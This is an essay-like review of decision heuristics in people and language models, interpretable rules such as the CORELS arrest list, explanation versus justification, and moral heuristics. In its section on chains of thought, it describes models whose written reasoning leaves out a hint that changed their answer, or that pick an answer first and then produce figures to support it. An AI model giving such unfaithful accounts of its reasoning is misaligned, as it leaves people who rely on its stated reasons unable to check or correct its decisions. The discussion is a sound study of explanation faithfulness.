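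Fu and Sridharan tested the agent on 3,000 ambiguous commands based on household routines that five people had described. They compared it mainly with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that was no longer among the strongest when the paper appeared in August 2026. They gave GPT-5.1 the same history of each user and prompted it to reason step by step. The table shows how often each method found the right object, out of 66 in the home, when it had to choose without asking.

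| Method | Mild ambiguity ("fruit" for an apple) | Strong ambiguity ("it" for an apple) | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.5% | 20.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 after the logical filter | 54.0% | 22.9% | 35.9% |
| Weighted sum, habits recorded by object | 38.7% | 18.7% | 25.7% |
| Weighted sum, habits recorded by shared features | 63.1% | 35.6% | 46.8% |
| Full agent, which also learns sequences | 74.2% | 54.7% | 62.7% |

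The last three methods all use the same filter and the same rule for combining scores, yet their average accuracy ranges from 25.7 to 62.7 per cent, and the simplest does worse than GPT-5.1. The advantage therefore comes from the information that goes into the rule. Before it meets any user, the agent identifies 2,508 combinations of features that tend to occur together, such as emitting light and containing light bulbs. What it learns about someone's use of a chandelier then also counts as evidence about a lamp. It also learns sequences, for example that a user tends to switch on a light after handling something to read.

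The test also favoured a method that learns habits, because Fu and Sridharan made sure that each user's preferences were consistent and differed from other users'. They gave GPT-5.1 the users' histories but not the combinations of features, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would have used those combinations even better.

Fu and Sridharan object to Parpart and colleagues' account of heuristics as extreme priors because it assumes that all possible states and outcomes are known. They say heuristics are meant for an open world, where they aren't all known. But in their test, the agent had complete information about the state of the house, and the right answer was always one of 66 listed objects. They eventually want to build a toolbox of heuristics and large models that selects whichever suits the problem. This experiment doesn't test such a toolbox, since it uses GPT-5.1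 as a competitor and the agent's scores come from counts and word similarities.

### Heuristics as instruments and heuristics picked up by imitation

Researchers first looked for heuristics in language models by giving them Tversky and Kahneman's problems. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports several familiar effects in GPT-3.5, including anchoring, in which an earlier number influences a later estimate. It suggests that patterns in language may be enough to produce these effects without the thoughts and feelings behind them in people.

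Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish two ways an AI system might come to use a heuristic. In instrumental use, the system matches its effort to the task, reasoning exactly when it can and taking a shortcut when exact reasoning would take too much computation. In mimetic absorption, the system has picked up the shortcut by imitating people and uses it regardless of the task. For example, a game-playing system that used heuristics instrumentally would simplify 100-dimensional chess but play noughts and crosses perfectly, while one that had absorbed them by imitation might take shortcuts in both games.

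They tested for imitation with variations on the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When the researchers changed only Linda's name, GPT-4-Turbo never made this mistake in 100 trials. They then wrote new problems, in which the model read a short paragraph about a hobby and judged whether its author was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and enjoy the hobby. The model chose the less probable answer 73 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent when they changed the wording again. Apparently it had learned the right answer to a famous problem without learning to apply the principle reliably elsewhere.

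To look for instrumental use, Mukherjee and Chang used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. Suppose that the fraction is 0.9. The average can't be above 100, so it makes no sense to pick more than 90. If everyone realises this, it makes no sense to pick more than 81, and so on. After *n* rounds of this reasoning, the highest sensible choice is

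100 × 0.9ⁿ,

which gets ever closer to zero. After 26 rounds it is about 6.5.

Mukherjee and Chang told GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo to reason for a set number of rounds, and informed them that all the other players were copies of the same model with the same instructions. With 26 rounds, GPT-4-Turbo picked 0.1 or less in over 55 per cent of trials, and GPT-4's choices averaged 1.0. The models often skipped the calculation and gave zero, the textbook answer for unlimited rounds. GPT-4, which can process much less text at once, did this more often. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the models used the shortcut to save effort on difficult calculations.

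This conclusion is doubtful. Both models had room to write about 3,000 words, enough for the whole calculation, and telling them so made no clear difference. Zero is also not obviously a bad choice. If every copy picks zero, they all tie, and no copy could do better by picking another number.

Another difficulty is that Mukherjee and Chang themselves trace the answer of zero to explanations of the game in the models' training text. On this account, the models learned the shortcut from text and used it mainly when the calculation was hard. The distinction between imitating a heuristic and using it as an instrument therefore combines two questions, where a system got the heuristic and whether it uses it selectively. A medical student who learns a rule of thumb from a textbook and saves it for emergencies is doing both.

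### Popularity and the recognition heuristic

These models are now several generations old, and their tests did not resemble the Berlin group's. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten freely available language models which of two cities has more inhabitants, which of two rivers is longer, and similar questions on eight other subjects. They also asked each model separately for the figures, so they could check its choices against both the facts and its own numbers.

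All the models would have been right substantially more often if they had simply chosen the option with the higher number by their own figures. To find out what influenced their choices, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which four possible cues varied independently. These were whether the right answer was the more popular option (measured by page views), whether it came first in the question, whether its name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own figures favoured it. Each cue favoured the right answer in exactly half of the pairs. They measured its influence by the ratio

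(share of right choices when the cue favours the right answer) / (share of right choices when it does not).

A ratio of 1.2 could mean that a model was right 60 per cent of the time when the cue pointed to the right answer and 50 per cent when it didn't. The ratio for popularity was between about 1.1 and 1.25. The order of the two names had a stronger influence, with a ratio of almost 2 for one of the smallest models. For the largest models, the ratio for their own figures was about 1.5.

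A preference for the more popular option looks like the recognition heuristic, but it differs in two ways. The researchers chose the most popular examples of each subject, so the models had probably seen nearly all the names in training and could hardly ever have used the heuristic, which requires one option to be unfamiliar. Popularity was also a fairly weak influence, whereas recognition is supposed to settle the choice by itself.

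The experiment also found no less-is-more effect, since the models did worse by not using information they had. Popularity couldn't help in the selected pairs because they were chosen so that it was right exactly half the time. In ordinary questions it often favours the right answer, as with Mount Everest, which is famous because it is so tall.

The largest models, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), chose between figures and shortcuts more sensibly than the small ones. They tended to follow their own figures when the two numbers were far apart, and shortcuts when the figures were unreliable. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern. This is better evidence of instrumental use than the number-picking game, because researchers could check when the figures were reliable. But it is only a correlation, and several of these models date from before 2025.

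### Reasoning models and conversational models

More recent models seem to fall into two groups when they choose between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They compared all the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. This agent values a 70 per cent chance of $100 at 0.7 × $100 = $70, so it prefers the gamble to a certain $65.

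Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as this agent would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest of the seven leading models, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the imaginary agent's, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise the expected payoff.

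The conversational models' most obvious irregularity was that they often changed their choice when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the two gambles. This irregularity was not a human one either, as people were much closer to the reasoning models, which rarely changed their choice.

Training on human text doesn't determine how a model chooses. In the Qwen family of models, a version trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like other reasoning models, while the conversational version behaved like other conversational models. If a designer relies on a language model to reproduce human heuristics, further training to improve its mathematics could remove them.

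When they had to add a one-sentence explanation, most conversational models moved towards choosing the option with the highest expected payoff, but they moved back somewhat when the explanation had to be mathematical. This may seem to support the idea that more deliberation can make decisions worse, which *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) develops mathematically. In its theory, someone who is uncertain enough about the cues' reliability should stop after a limited number of them, and under stricter conditions this gives exactly the same choices as take-the-best. The theory's proponents see language models as a particularly clean way to test such effects.

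But the gambles do not test take-the-best, because the highest expected payoff depends on every probability and amount. A model that came closer to it after a short explanation had not succeeded by ignoring information. A direct test would give a model several cues of known validity, as Newell and Shanks did with people, and include pairs of options for which take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum lead to different choices. Researchers would also have to vary the price of information, since people's use of take-the-best depends heavily on it.

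### Which deviations are errors

The Berlin group's distinction between coherence and correspondence helps to sort these results. If a model's answer is that the Danube is longer than the Nile when the Danube comes first in the question, and the reverse when the Nile does, its answers are incoherent, and one of them also fails to correspond to the facts. GPT-4-Turbo's answers about hobbies and jobs were incoherent too, since a person can't be more likely to have two characteristics than one of them. But the people were invented, so those answers can't be checked against facts.

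A model can also contradict itself and still give the right answer. It may give figures that put two rivers in the wrong order, then correctly choose the more famous river. A model that always followed its own figures would be perfectly coherent in this sense, but it would be wrong whenever the figures were in the wrong order.

Choices between gambles are harder to classify. Someone who prefers a certain $65 to a 70 per cent chance of $100 gives up $5 on average, but she may reasonably dislike risk. No fact makes her choice wrong, and she can prefer this without contradicting herself. A low correlation with the agent that maximises expected payoffs therefore does not measure error.

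The same applies to Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency between gains and losses. A chooser scores as consistent if her preference reverses when the gains become losses of the same size. Suppose the cautious person must now choose between losing $65 for certain and a 70 per cent chance of losing $100. She again takes the certain option, which costs less on average and carries no risk. She scores as completely inconsistent, although she avoided risk both times.

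Ge and colleagues also compared choices from stated probabilities with choices from a list of past results. The conversational models chose very differently in the two cases. But a list of 20 results can differ from the stated probability by chance. In one of the researchers' examples, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of $100 pays out 15 times in 20, or 75 per cent. If the alternative were a certain $72, someone maximising the expected payoff should take the $72 if she reads the probability, but may reasonably gamble if she sees only the results, which average $75. Many models came closer to the highest expected payoff with 100 results than with 20, as one would expect if chance differences explained part of the change.

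The clearest test is to swap the order of two options, because the order carries no information about either. A choice that depends on the order is an error unless the model is indifferent between the options. Conversational models do badly on this test, whereas people mostly don't.

### Whether similar answers show a similar process

Even if language models answered like people, they might not use the same rules. Researchers often can't tell from answers alone which rule produced them, and the same is true in research on people.

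Ge and colleagues, for example, described the choices of people and language models with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. One parameter in the theory represents attitude to risk and another the treatment of small probabilities, and both equal 1 for someone who maximises expected payoff. In one version of the theory, the estimates on gambles with stated probabilities were 0.87 and 0.79 for people and 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. In another version, the estimates for people were 0.04 and 0.13, which made them look very different from the language models. Both versions fitted the choices about equally well, so whether people and GPT-5.1 appear to have similar attitudes to risk depends on which version is used.

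Lehmann and colleagues found that a simple formula using popularity, word association and order predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did. This shows which features of a question predict a choice, but not what calculation the model carries out, and the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings. The reasoning a model writes out before answering doesn't settle this either, because in many of the examples they read, the model seemed to have chosen an answer first and then produced figures to support it.

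People and machines may also give similar answers because they have adapted to the same environment, even if they reach those answers through different processes. This may be why the networks that Jagadish and colleagues trained resembled people without learning from human answers.

Showing that people and a model share a process would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would need to show that both make the same choices on problems where the candidate rules disagree, and that both respond in the same way when a cue changes or becomes harder to obtain. As Lehmann and colleagues suggest, they could also change a value stored inside the model and see whether its choices change accordingly. Until then, the third premise is safest for machines whose designers wrote the rule. A language model that gives the same answer as a person following take-the-best may have compared every cue, reproduced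 the answer to a similar question in its training data, or picked whichever option came first.

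## What a simple rule explains and what it leaves unexplained

Designers who write a machine's rule themselves can also publish it. People who ask for an explanation may want different things, and a published rule provides only some of them, though according to the fourth premise it is all the explanation anyone needs.

### Four questions about one decision

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that is short enough to examine completely. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

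1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree with three questions and four exits. A program called CORELS derived it from records in Broward County, Florida. Suppose the tree predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. He might ask which steps produced the prediction, what would have changed it, why the tree uses these cues in this order, and why the prediction is right.

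He can see from the rule exactly which steps produced the prediction. The program checked his sex and age, which met the first condition, and stopped without checking his record.

He can also work out what would have changed the prediction. The rule predicts no arrest for a woman of 19 or a man of 21 if they have no prior offences. If he still has none when he turns 21, his prediction will change to no arrest. But he can't learn from the rule whether growing older will make him less likely to be arrested. Rudin draws the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

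To find out why the rule uses these cues, he needs to know how CORELS chose them. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of known cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The designer sets λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 34 per cent of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Adding a fourth rule that cuts the errors to 33.5 per cent would raise the score to 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so the program leaves it out. The finished list doesn't contain λ, the Florida records, or the cues that the program rejected.

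The order of the conditions makes no difference to the prediction for this man, because any one of the three is enough to predict an arrest, but in take-the-best the order of the cues can decide the answer. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of judging which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, where the attendance rate comes first because it is the most valid cue. Someone who reads only the rule will see that attendance comes first, but not how valid it is or whether anyone has checked.

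Whether the prediction is right depends partly on a fact that nobody will know for two years. Until then, the best evidence is how often the rule has been right about other people, which isn't part of the rule. If a judge detains a young man because of the prediction, he can also ask whether it is right to detain someone for being young and male, which even a perfect record of predictions would not settle.

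A 1928 criminological model scored people's risk of violating parole, adding points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A recent immigrant could have read the model and calculated his own score, but he would still have had good reason to object.

The fourth premise is therefore true for questions about what the system did or what would have changed its output, but false for questions about why the rule has this form or why its output is right. A readable rule still helps with the second kind of question, because people can see what to ask about. The 19-year-old man can see that the rule uses his sex and demand that someone defend this.

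### Explanations added afterwards

A black box is a model that people can't inspect, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Engineers often try to explain one by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, designers should instead use models that people can read.

Her main objection is that the second model can't be completely faithful. If it did exactly what the original does, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misrepresents it in the other 10 per cent, and a user may not know which ones.

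Even a simple model that agrees perfectly with a complex one may not explain it, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its predictions, found that race contributed to them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish what COMPAS calculates, though this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

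Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a related objection to LIME, a popular method that explains one decision at a time by fitting a weighted sum to the black box's outputs near that case. Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score of *x*², where *x* is a measure of income. Near *x* = 1, the score rises by about 2 for each unit of income, and near *x* = 3 it rises by about 6. Applicants at these two incomes would therefore get different explanations from the same model, and neither would describe how the model treats everyone.

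Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest for explanations of a whole model. A single decision can have a short, accurate explanation even if the model is long. In the example, "You are a man of 19" fully explains the prediction without the other conditions. Rudin acknowledges that such explanations are possible for long lists of logical rules. They are much harder to give when a model combines thousands of inputs, because there may be no short list of conditions that determines the output.

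Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If a clerk gets 1 per cent of entries wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

For the three entries that the short rule uses (age, sex and number of prior offences), it is about 0.03. COMPAS also does not use the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the system leaves it out, which they could check if the rule were published.

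She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

Rudin wants models that look as if a person wrote them, but she wants a computer to find the best ones, so she is not arguing for *human* heuristics. She even criticises the older tree-building method behind the heart attack tree, which she says can produce 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

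### Whether readable rules are accurate enough

Rudin denies that readable rules are generally much less accurate than other models when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. On the Broward County data, the short rule and COMPAS had similar rates of missed arrests and false alarms. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team more than the choice of method, because they could find and correct errors in the data.

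Rudin also gives a scoring system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 years old, one for having at least two prior arrests, and further points for other aspects of the person's record. It subtracts one point for being 40 or older. The table in her paper, which converts each score *s* into a risk, follows the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − *s*)).

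A man of 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73 per cent. At 30 he would score 1 (50 per cent), and at 45 he would score 0 (27 per cent). Each item adds or subtracts one point, so the rule is close to tallying, except that a computer chose the items and cut-offs.

The best evidence on bail comes from *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), which develops statistical rules that judges, doctors and managers can apply without a computer. The rules did significantly better than judges and about as well as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and in this case used all the available information. The same pattern held in 22 other sets of decisions.

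The comparison with judges is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a rule would release 100 people, of whom a judge released 80 and detained 20, and 8 of the 80 failed to return to court. If the other 20 would have failed to return at the same rate, the rule's total is 10 failures. But if the judge detained them for good reasons that don't appear in the records, 6 of them might have failed to return, which makes the total 14. Jung and colleagues use causal inference to estimate these missing outcomes, so their result depends partly on how well the records capture what the judges knew.

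Gigerenzer also uses recidivism to illustrate psychological AI. He takes a finding from memory research, that people recall less precise numbers better, and applies it to the design of algorithms that predict reoffending. He presents this as proof that psychology can help produce efficient and transparent algorithms. However, a computer can store a weight of 0.873 as easily as a weight of 1, so rounding makes memory easier only for the people who have to remember or apply the rule.

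All these rules work with facts already recorded in a table, such as age and number of arrests. Babic and colleagues also favour simple models for critical decisions, but doubt that anyone can build them for images, free text or whole medical records. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box. Her experience was mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and she was not writing about systems that hold conversations.

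### Whether people understand rules better than weights

A person can use a published rule only if she can follow it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of explaining a neural network's decisions. The network used six facts about each item to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. Some participants saw a small decision tree, and others saw a list of weights to multiply by the facts and add up. A third group saw one or the other at random on each trial.

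The researchers recruited 340 participants online, who did two tasks of 40 trials each. They first predicted the network's decision, which requires knowing what steps produce an output. Then they tried to reverse a decision by altering one fact, which requires knowing what would change it. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, where people had to rely on memory. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on the prediction task. The table shows the clearest results for the groups that saw only rules or only weights.

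| Task | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision, explanation visible | rules 74.8% | rules 78.7%, weights 65.6% |
| Predict the decision, explanation hidden | rules 63.9%, weights 72.3% | rules 63.9% |
| Reverse the decision | rules 26.8%, weights 43.6% | no significant difference |

Rules helped when people could see them, but people had trouble remembering them. One student in a smaller preliminary study compared a wine with a threshold of 0.56 instead of the correct 0.72. People who had learned weights did about as well without the list in front of them as with it, possibly because many of them had never used the exact numbers. In the preliminary study, some participants noted whether each fact counted for or against a decision and judged by eye how large it was, which is closer to tallying than to computing a weighted sum.

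The better format depended on the task and the data. Weights worked better for the wines, where the facts contributed more or less independently, and rules worked better for the mushrooms, where the relationships were less regular. Making the explanations longer had no significant effect, although the longest tree had only three levels.

The low scores for reversing a decision were partly due to flaws in the explanations. Both the tree and the weights were imitations of the network that matched its decisions in 90 per cent of the trials. A participant could follow the tree correctly, move a wine across a threshold, and find that the network's decision stayed the same. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude from simulations of users that the tree represented the network's thresholds badly for wine. If the tree had been the system, crossing the right threshold would always have reversed the decision.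 The study is therefore stronger evidence for Rudin's objection to imitations than against rules.

The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the scores come from roughly the better-performing half of participants, who had practised with the explanations for most of an hour. A defendant who sees a rule once, in court, might do considerably worse. The researchers also didn't ask participants why the rules had the form they did, or whether the network's decisions were right.

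### When a language model states the rule

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If asked which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, it might write that School A has lower attendance and therefore the higher dropout rate. This written reasoning follows take-the-best, but the model may have chosen School A because the question listed it first.

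Researchers can test the stated rule by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as the rule implies. They can reverse the attendance figures and see whether the model switches to School B. They can also swap the order of the schools without changing the figures. If the answer depends on the order and not on the attendance figures, the rule in the chain of thought did not produce it.

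Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert chose School B. Suppose the hint changes the model's answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, or 30 per cent. In the other 28, it gives a different reason for an answer the model would not have given without the hint. The test can show that an explanation leaves out something important, but a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be wrong about what else influenced the answer.

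There is already some reason for doubt, because the models Lehmann and colleagues tested often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to support it.

A chain of thought has one advantage over the explanations that Rudin criticises, in that the model writes it before the answer, so it can influence the answer. In Ge and colleagues' experiment with gambles, for example, most conversational models changed some of their choices when they had to add an explanation. But a language model can still write down a condition and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it, whereas the conditions in the CORELS list fully determine the output.

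A designer who wants the certainty of a simple rule could have the language model collect the facts and a separate program apply the rule. The last step would then be fully readable, but the model could still get a fact wrong, and its explanation of how it found the attendance figures would be no more reliable than before.

### Explanation or justification

Babic and colleagues think that much of this effort is misdirected, because people affected by a decision usually need a justification. They rely on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the donation service will test him. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him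 without putting anyone at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that trust does not require understanding. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because it has gone through trials and credible institutions oversee its use. Similarly, an appeals court normally asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what went on in her mind. They conclude that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable and someone can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms.

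They also argue that understanding an algorithm is not sufficient for trusting it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor kidneys that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

This is correct, but the example is also a good argument for readable rules, because someone who could read the rule would find the penalty immediately. Suppose the penalty lowers a patient's chance of a kidney within a year from 50 to 45 per cent. An investigator would need records of about 1,600 drivers of red sports cars and as many other patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this from outcomes alone, by the usual statistical standards.

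Justifications can also depend on explanations. Babic and colleagues describe a queue of 100 patients for kidneys in which 50 White patients, who are older and in poor health, fill the first 50 places and 50 Black patients, who are young and healthy, fill the rest. They find this hard to justify, but consider the reply that a fair lottery might have produced it. The probability that a fair lottery would put all the White patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so in practice something else must have produced the queue. But a less extreme inequality could come from either chance or discrimination, and a patient would need to know which. Babic and colleagues allow that a justification may rest on the process as well as the outcome, and if it does, someone has to find out what the process was.

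Reliability poses a similar difficulty. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network might pass every test at one hospital and fail when the hospital buys new equipment. Paracetamol has a long record in a very wide range of patients, but a new AI system may not, and knowing how it reaches its answers helps predict where it will go wrong.

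In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give a moral example in which the reason matters although the action is the same. One person donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another donates because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first responds appropriately to the situation. The second would presumably stop donating if he learned that the doctors had blue eyes. Knoks and Slavkovik also note that an agent that learns its behaviour from rewards based on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the fact that "it maximized the reward", although this may be a true explanation of the decision.

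Some philosophers object that people can't explain themselves either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In one experiment that supports this view, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

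But human reasons also affect what people do next. When researchers later showed the participants the same two faces again, those who had been tricked tended to choose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the change in people's views persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. On the mindshaping view in philosophy, a person who gives a reason partly commits herself to acting on it. If a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will criticise her, so she has an incentive to make her explanation true of her future decisions. A LIME explanation doesn't change the model it describes, so if LIME wrongly attributes the model's decisions to age, the model will go on using whatever it used before.

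This difference is real, although it is easy to exaggerate how consistently people follow the reasons they give. Behavioral Scientist reports that when nine radiologists judged the same gastric ulcers on two occasions, they contradicted themselves about 20 per cent of the time. A computer that runs a fixed rule never contradicts itself in this way. Its stated reason will hold for the next case without any commitment, because the same rule will decide that case too. A language model's chain of thought falls in between, since it can affect the rest of the answer but doesn't normally bind the model in its next conversation.

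*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that explainable AI can supply reasons for an opaque system's outputs that the public can assess, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. This seems reasonable when others can check the output independently, as scientists often can. It is less helpful for a defendant in jail, because detention prevents anyone from finding out whether the system's prediction was right.

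Babic and colleagues believe that people, not machines, should provide the justification, because facts alone cannot determine which ethical principles to adopt. On this view, the court that uses the CORELS list must defend detaining a man for being 19, and a hospital must defend the order in which it treats patients. Publishing the rule makes it harder for either institution to change its reasons unnoticed. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that this has caused a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest first. It may have good grounds for the switch, but patients are entitled to know that it happened and why.

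## From predicting facts to judging what ought to be done

A court that detains a young man because of a prediction has to defend both the prediction and the practice of detaining people on such grounds. The tests of simple rules on cities, house prices and flu are relevant only to the prediction. The fifth premise is that the rules' success in these tests extends to judgements about what ought to be done. This step is doubtful even when people make the judgements.

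### Cue validity without a criterion

Gigerenzer and Goldstein could work out the validity of the football cue because an almanac gave the cities' populations.

Suppose instead that two patients need the same kidney, and a doctor wants to know how good a cue longer waiting time is. Its validity would again be *R* / (*R* + *W*), but *R* would now be the number of past pairs in which the patient who had waited longer *ought* to have received the kidney, and *W* the number in which the other patient ought to have. No record lists who ought to have received the kidney, and without validities, take-the-best cannot order its cues. The Berlin group's competitions measured whether, on questions of fact, stopping at the first cue works better than weighing them all, but no one can measure this for the doctor's decision.

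The problem arises even if there are moral truths. An ordinary moral cue might then correlate with permissibility without anyone being able to show it, because researchers can only compare one moral judgement with another. They could check a cue to a university's confidential endowment against the actual figures if the university opened its books.

Scoring moral judgements requires a standard other than the almanac. The table uses invented validities for two cues about the kidney patients to show why the choice of standard matters.

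| What settles the right answer | "Has waited longer" | "Would gain more years of life" | Cue that take-the-best checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 0.70 | 0.60 | waiting time |
| Verdicts of transplant doctors | 0.55 | 0.75 | years gained |
| The goal of adding the most years of life | 0.50 | 1.00 | years gained |
| A moral theory on which people must take turns | 1.00 | 0.50 | waiting time |

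Scoring by majority opinion assumes either that most people are right or that agreement is what matters. It also makes some rules impossible to criticise. In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) lists "do what the majority of your peers do" among the heuristics behind moral behaviour, and notes that it can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities. If the same majority also determines which answers count as right, this rule scores 100 per cent in both cases.

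If we rely on experts to judge what ought to be done, we assume that they are good at ethics as well as at medicine or law. Superforecasters earned their reputation through a long record of checkable predictions. A doctor can earn a reputation for predicting survival in the same way, but not for deciding who deserves a kidney, unless someone has already settled what the right decisions were.

The two validities of 1.00 follow from definitions, not data. If the only goal is to add years of life, the patient who would gain more years is always the right choice, regardless of other considerations such as how long the other patient has waited. The moral theory in the last row rests on the opposite assumption, and a person who rejects it has no reason to care how well a rule matches the theory's results.

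### Heuristics as explanations of moral behaviour

Gigerenzer mostly avoids this difficulty by making a different claim. In 2008, he denied that heuristics are ideals and added that "their existence, however, poses normative questions". In the 2010 essay, he aims to explain what people do and to help them reach goals they already have, but he leaves open what those goals should be.

Besides imitation of one's peers, Gigerenzer's examples of such heuristics are dividing a resource equally, tit-for-tat (being kind at the first meeting, then copying what the other person did last), and leaving a default in place, which is what happens if a person makes no choice. He avoids the term "moral heuristics" because he thinks people use the same rules for moral and non-moral decisions. Cultures also change which decisions they treat as moral, as when smoking near other people went from a matter of taste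 to a moral issue.

Many drivers follow the default rule when they choose car insurance, which few people consider a moral question. Pennsylvania and New Jersey both offered drivers a choice between a policy with a full right to sue and a cheaper one with a restricted right. The full right was the default in Pennsylvania, and 79 per cent of drivers bought it. In New Jersey, where the restricted right was the default, only 30 per cent did. Gigerenzer acknowledges that nobody knows whether the people who keep defaults on moral questions also keep them on other questions.

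Researchers can test such claims without a moral criterion, because they only need to predict what a person does. The most informative situations are those in which two rules predict opposite actions. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 65 per cent continued to 450 volts. A partial repeat in 2006 included a condition in which a second participant, secretly working with the researchers, refused to continue after 90 volts. Someone who imitates others should then stop, while someone who obeys authority should carry on. In this condition, 63 per cent carried on, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw nobody refuse. Authority had the stronger influence here, although participants saw only one person refuse, not a majority of their peers.

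A model containing the rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests" would correctly predict what most of these participants did, but nobody would offer it as moral advice for that laboratory. People may well use the same heuristics for factual and moral questions, which would make the fifth premise true as a claim about psychology. But the argument also depends on heuristics that succeed on factual questions also succeeding on moral ones.

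Gigerenzer goes one step beyond description by arguing that maximising is a poor ideal for moral decisions in an uncertain world. His first reason is that a heuristic can produce better results than trying to calculate the best action. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but for his own retirement he divided his money equally among investments. With 50 investments to choose from, his method would need about 500 years of stock data to do better than equal division.

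The second reason comes from the economist Richard Lipsey's theory of the second best. If a perfect result requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may not bring the result closer to perfect. For example, a treatment may combine a drug with a second drug that counteracts its side effects. If the first drug is unavailable, giving only the second may be worse than giving nothing. Similarly, a person who can't meet every condition for calculating the best action won't necessarily do better by meeting most of them.

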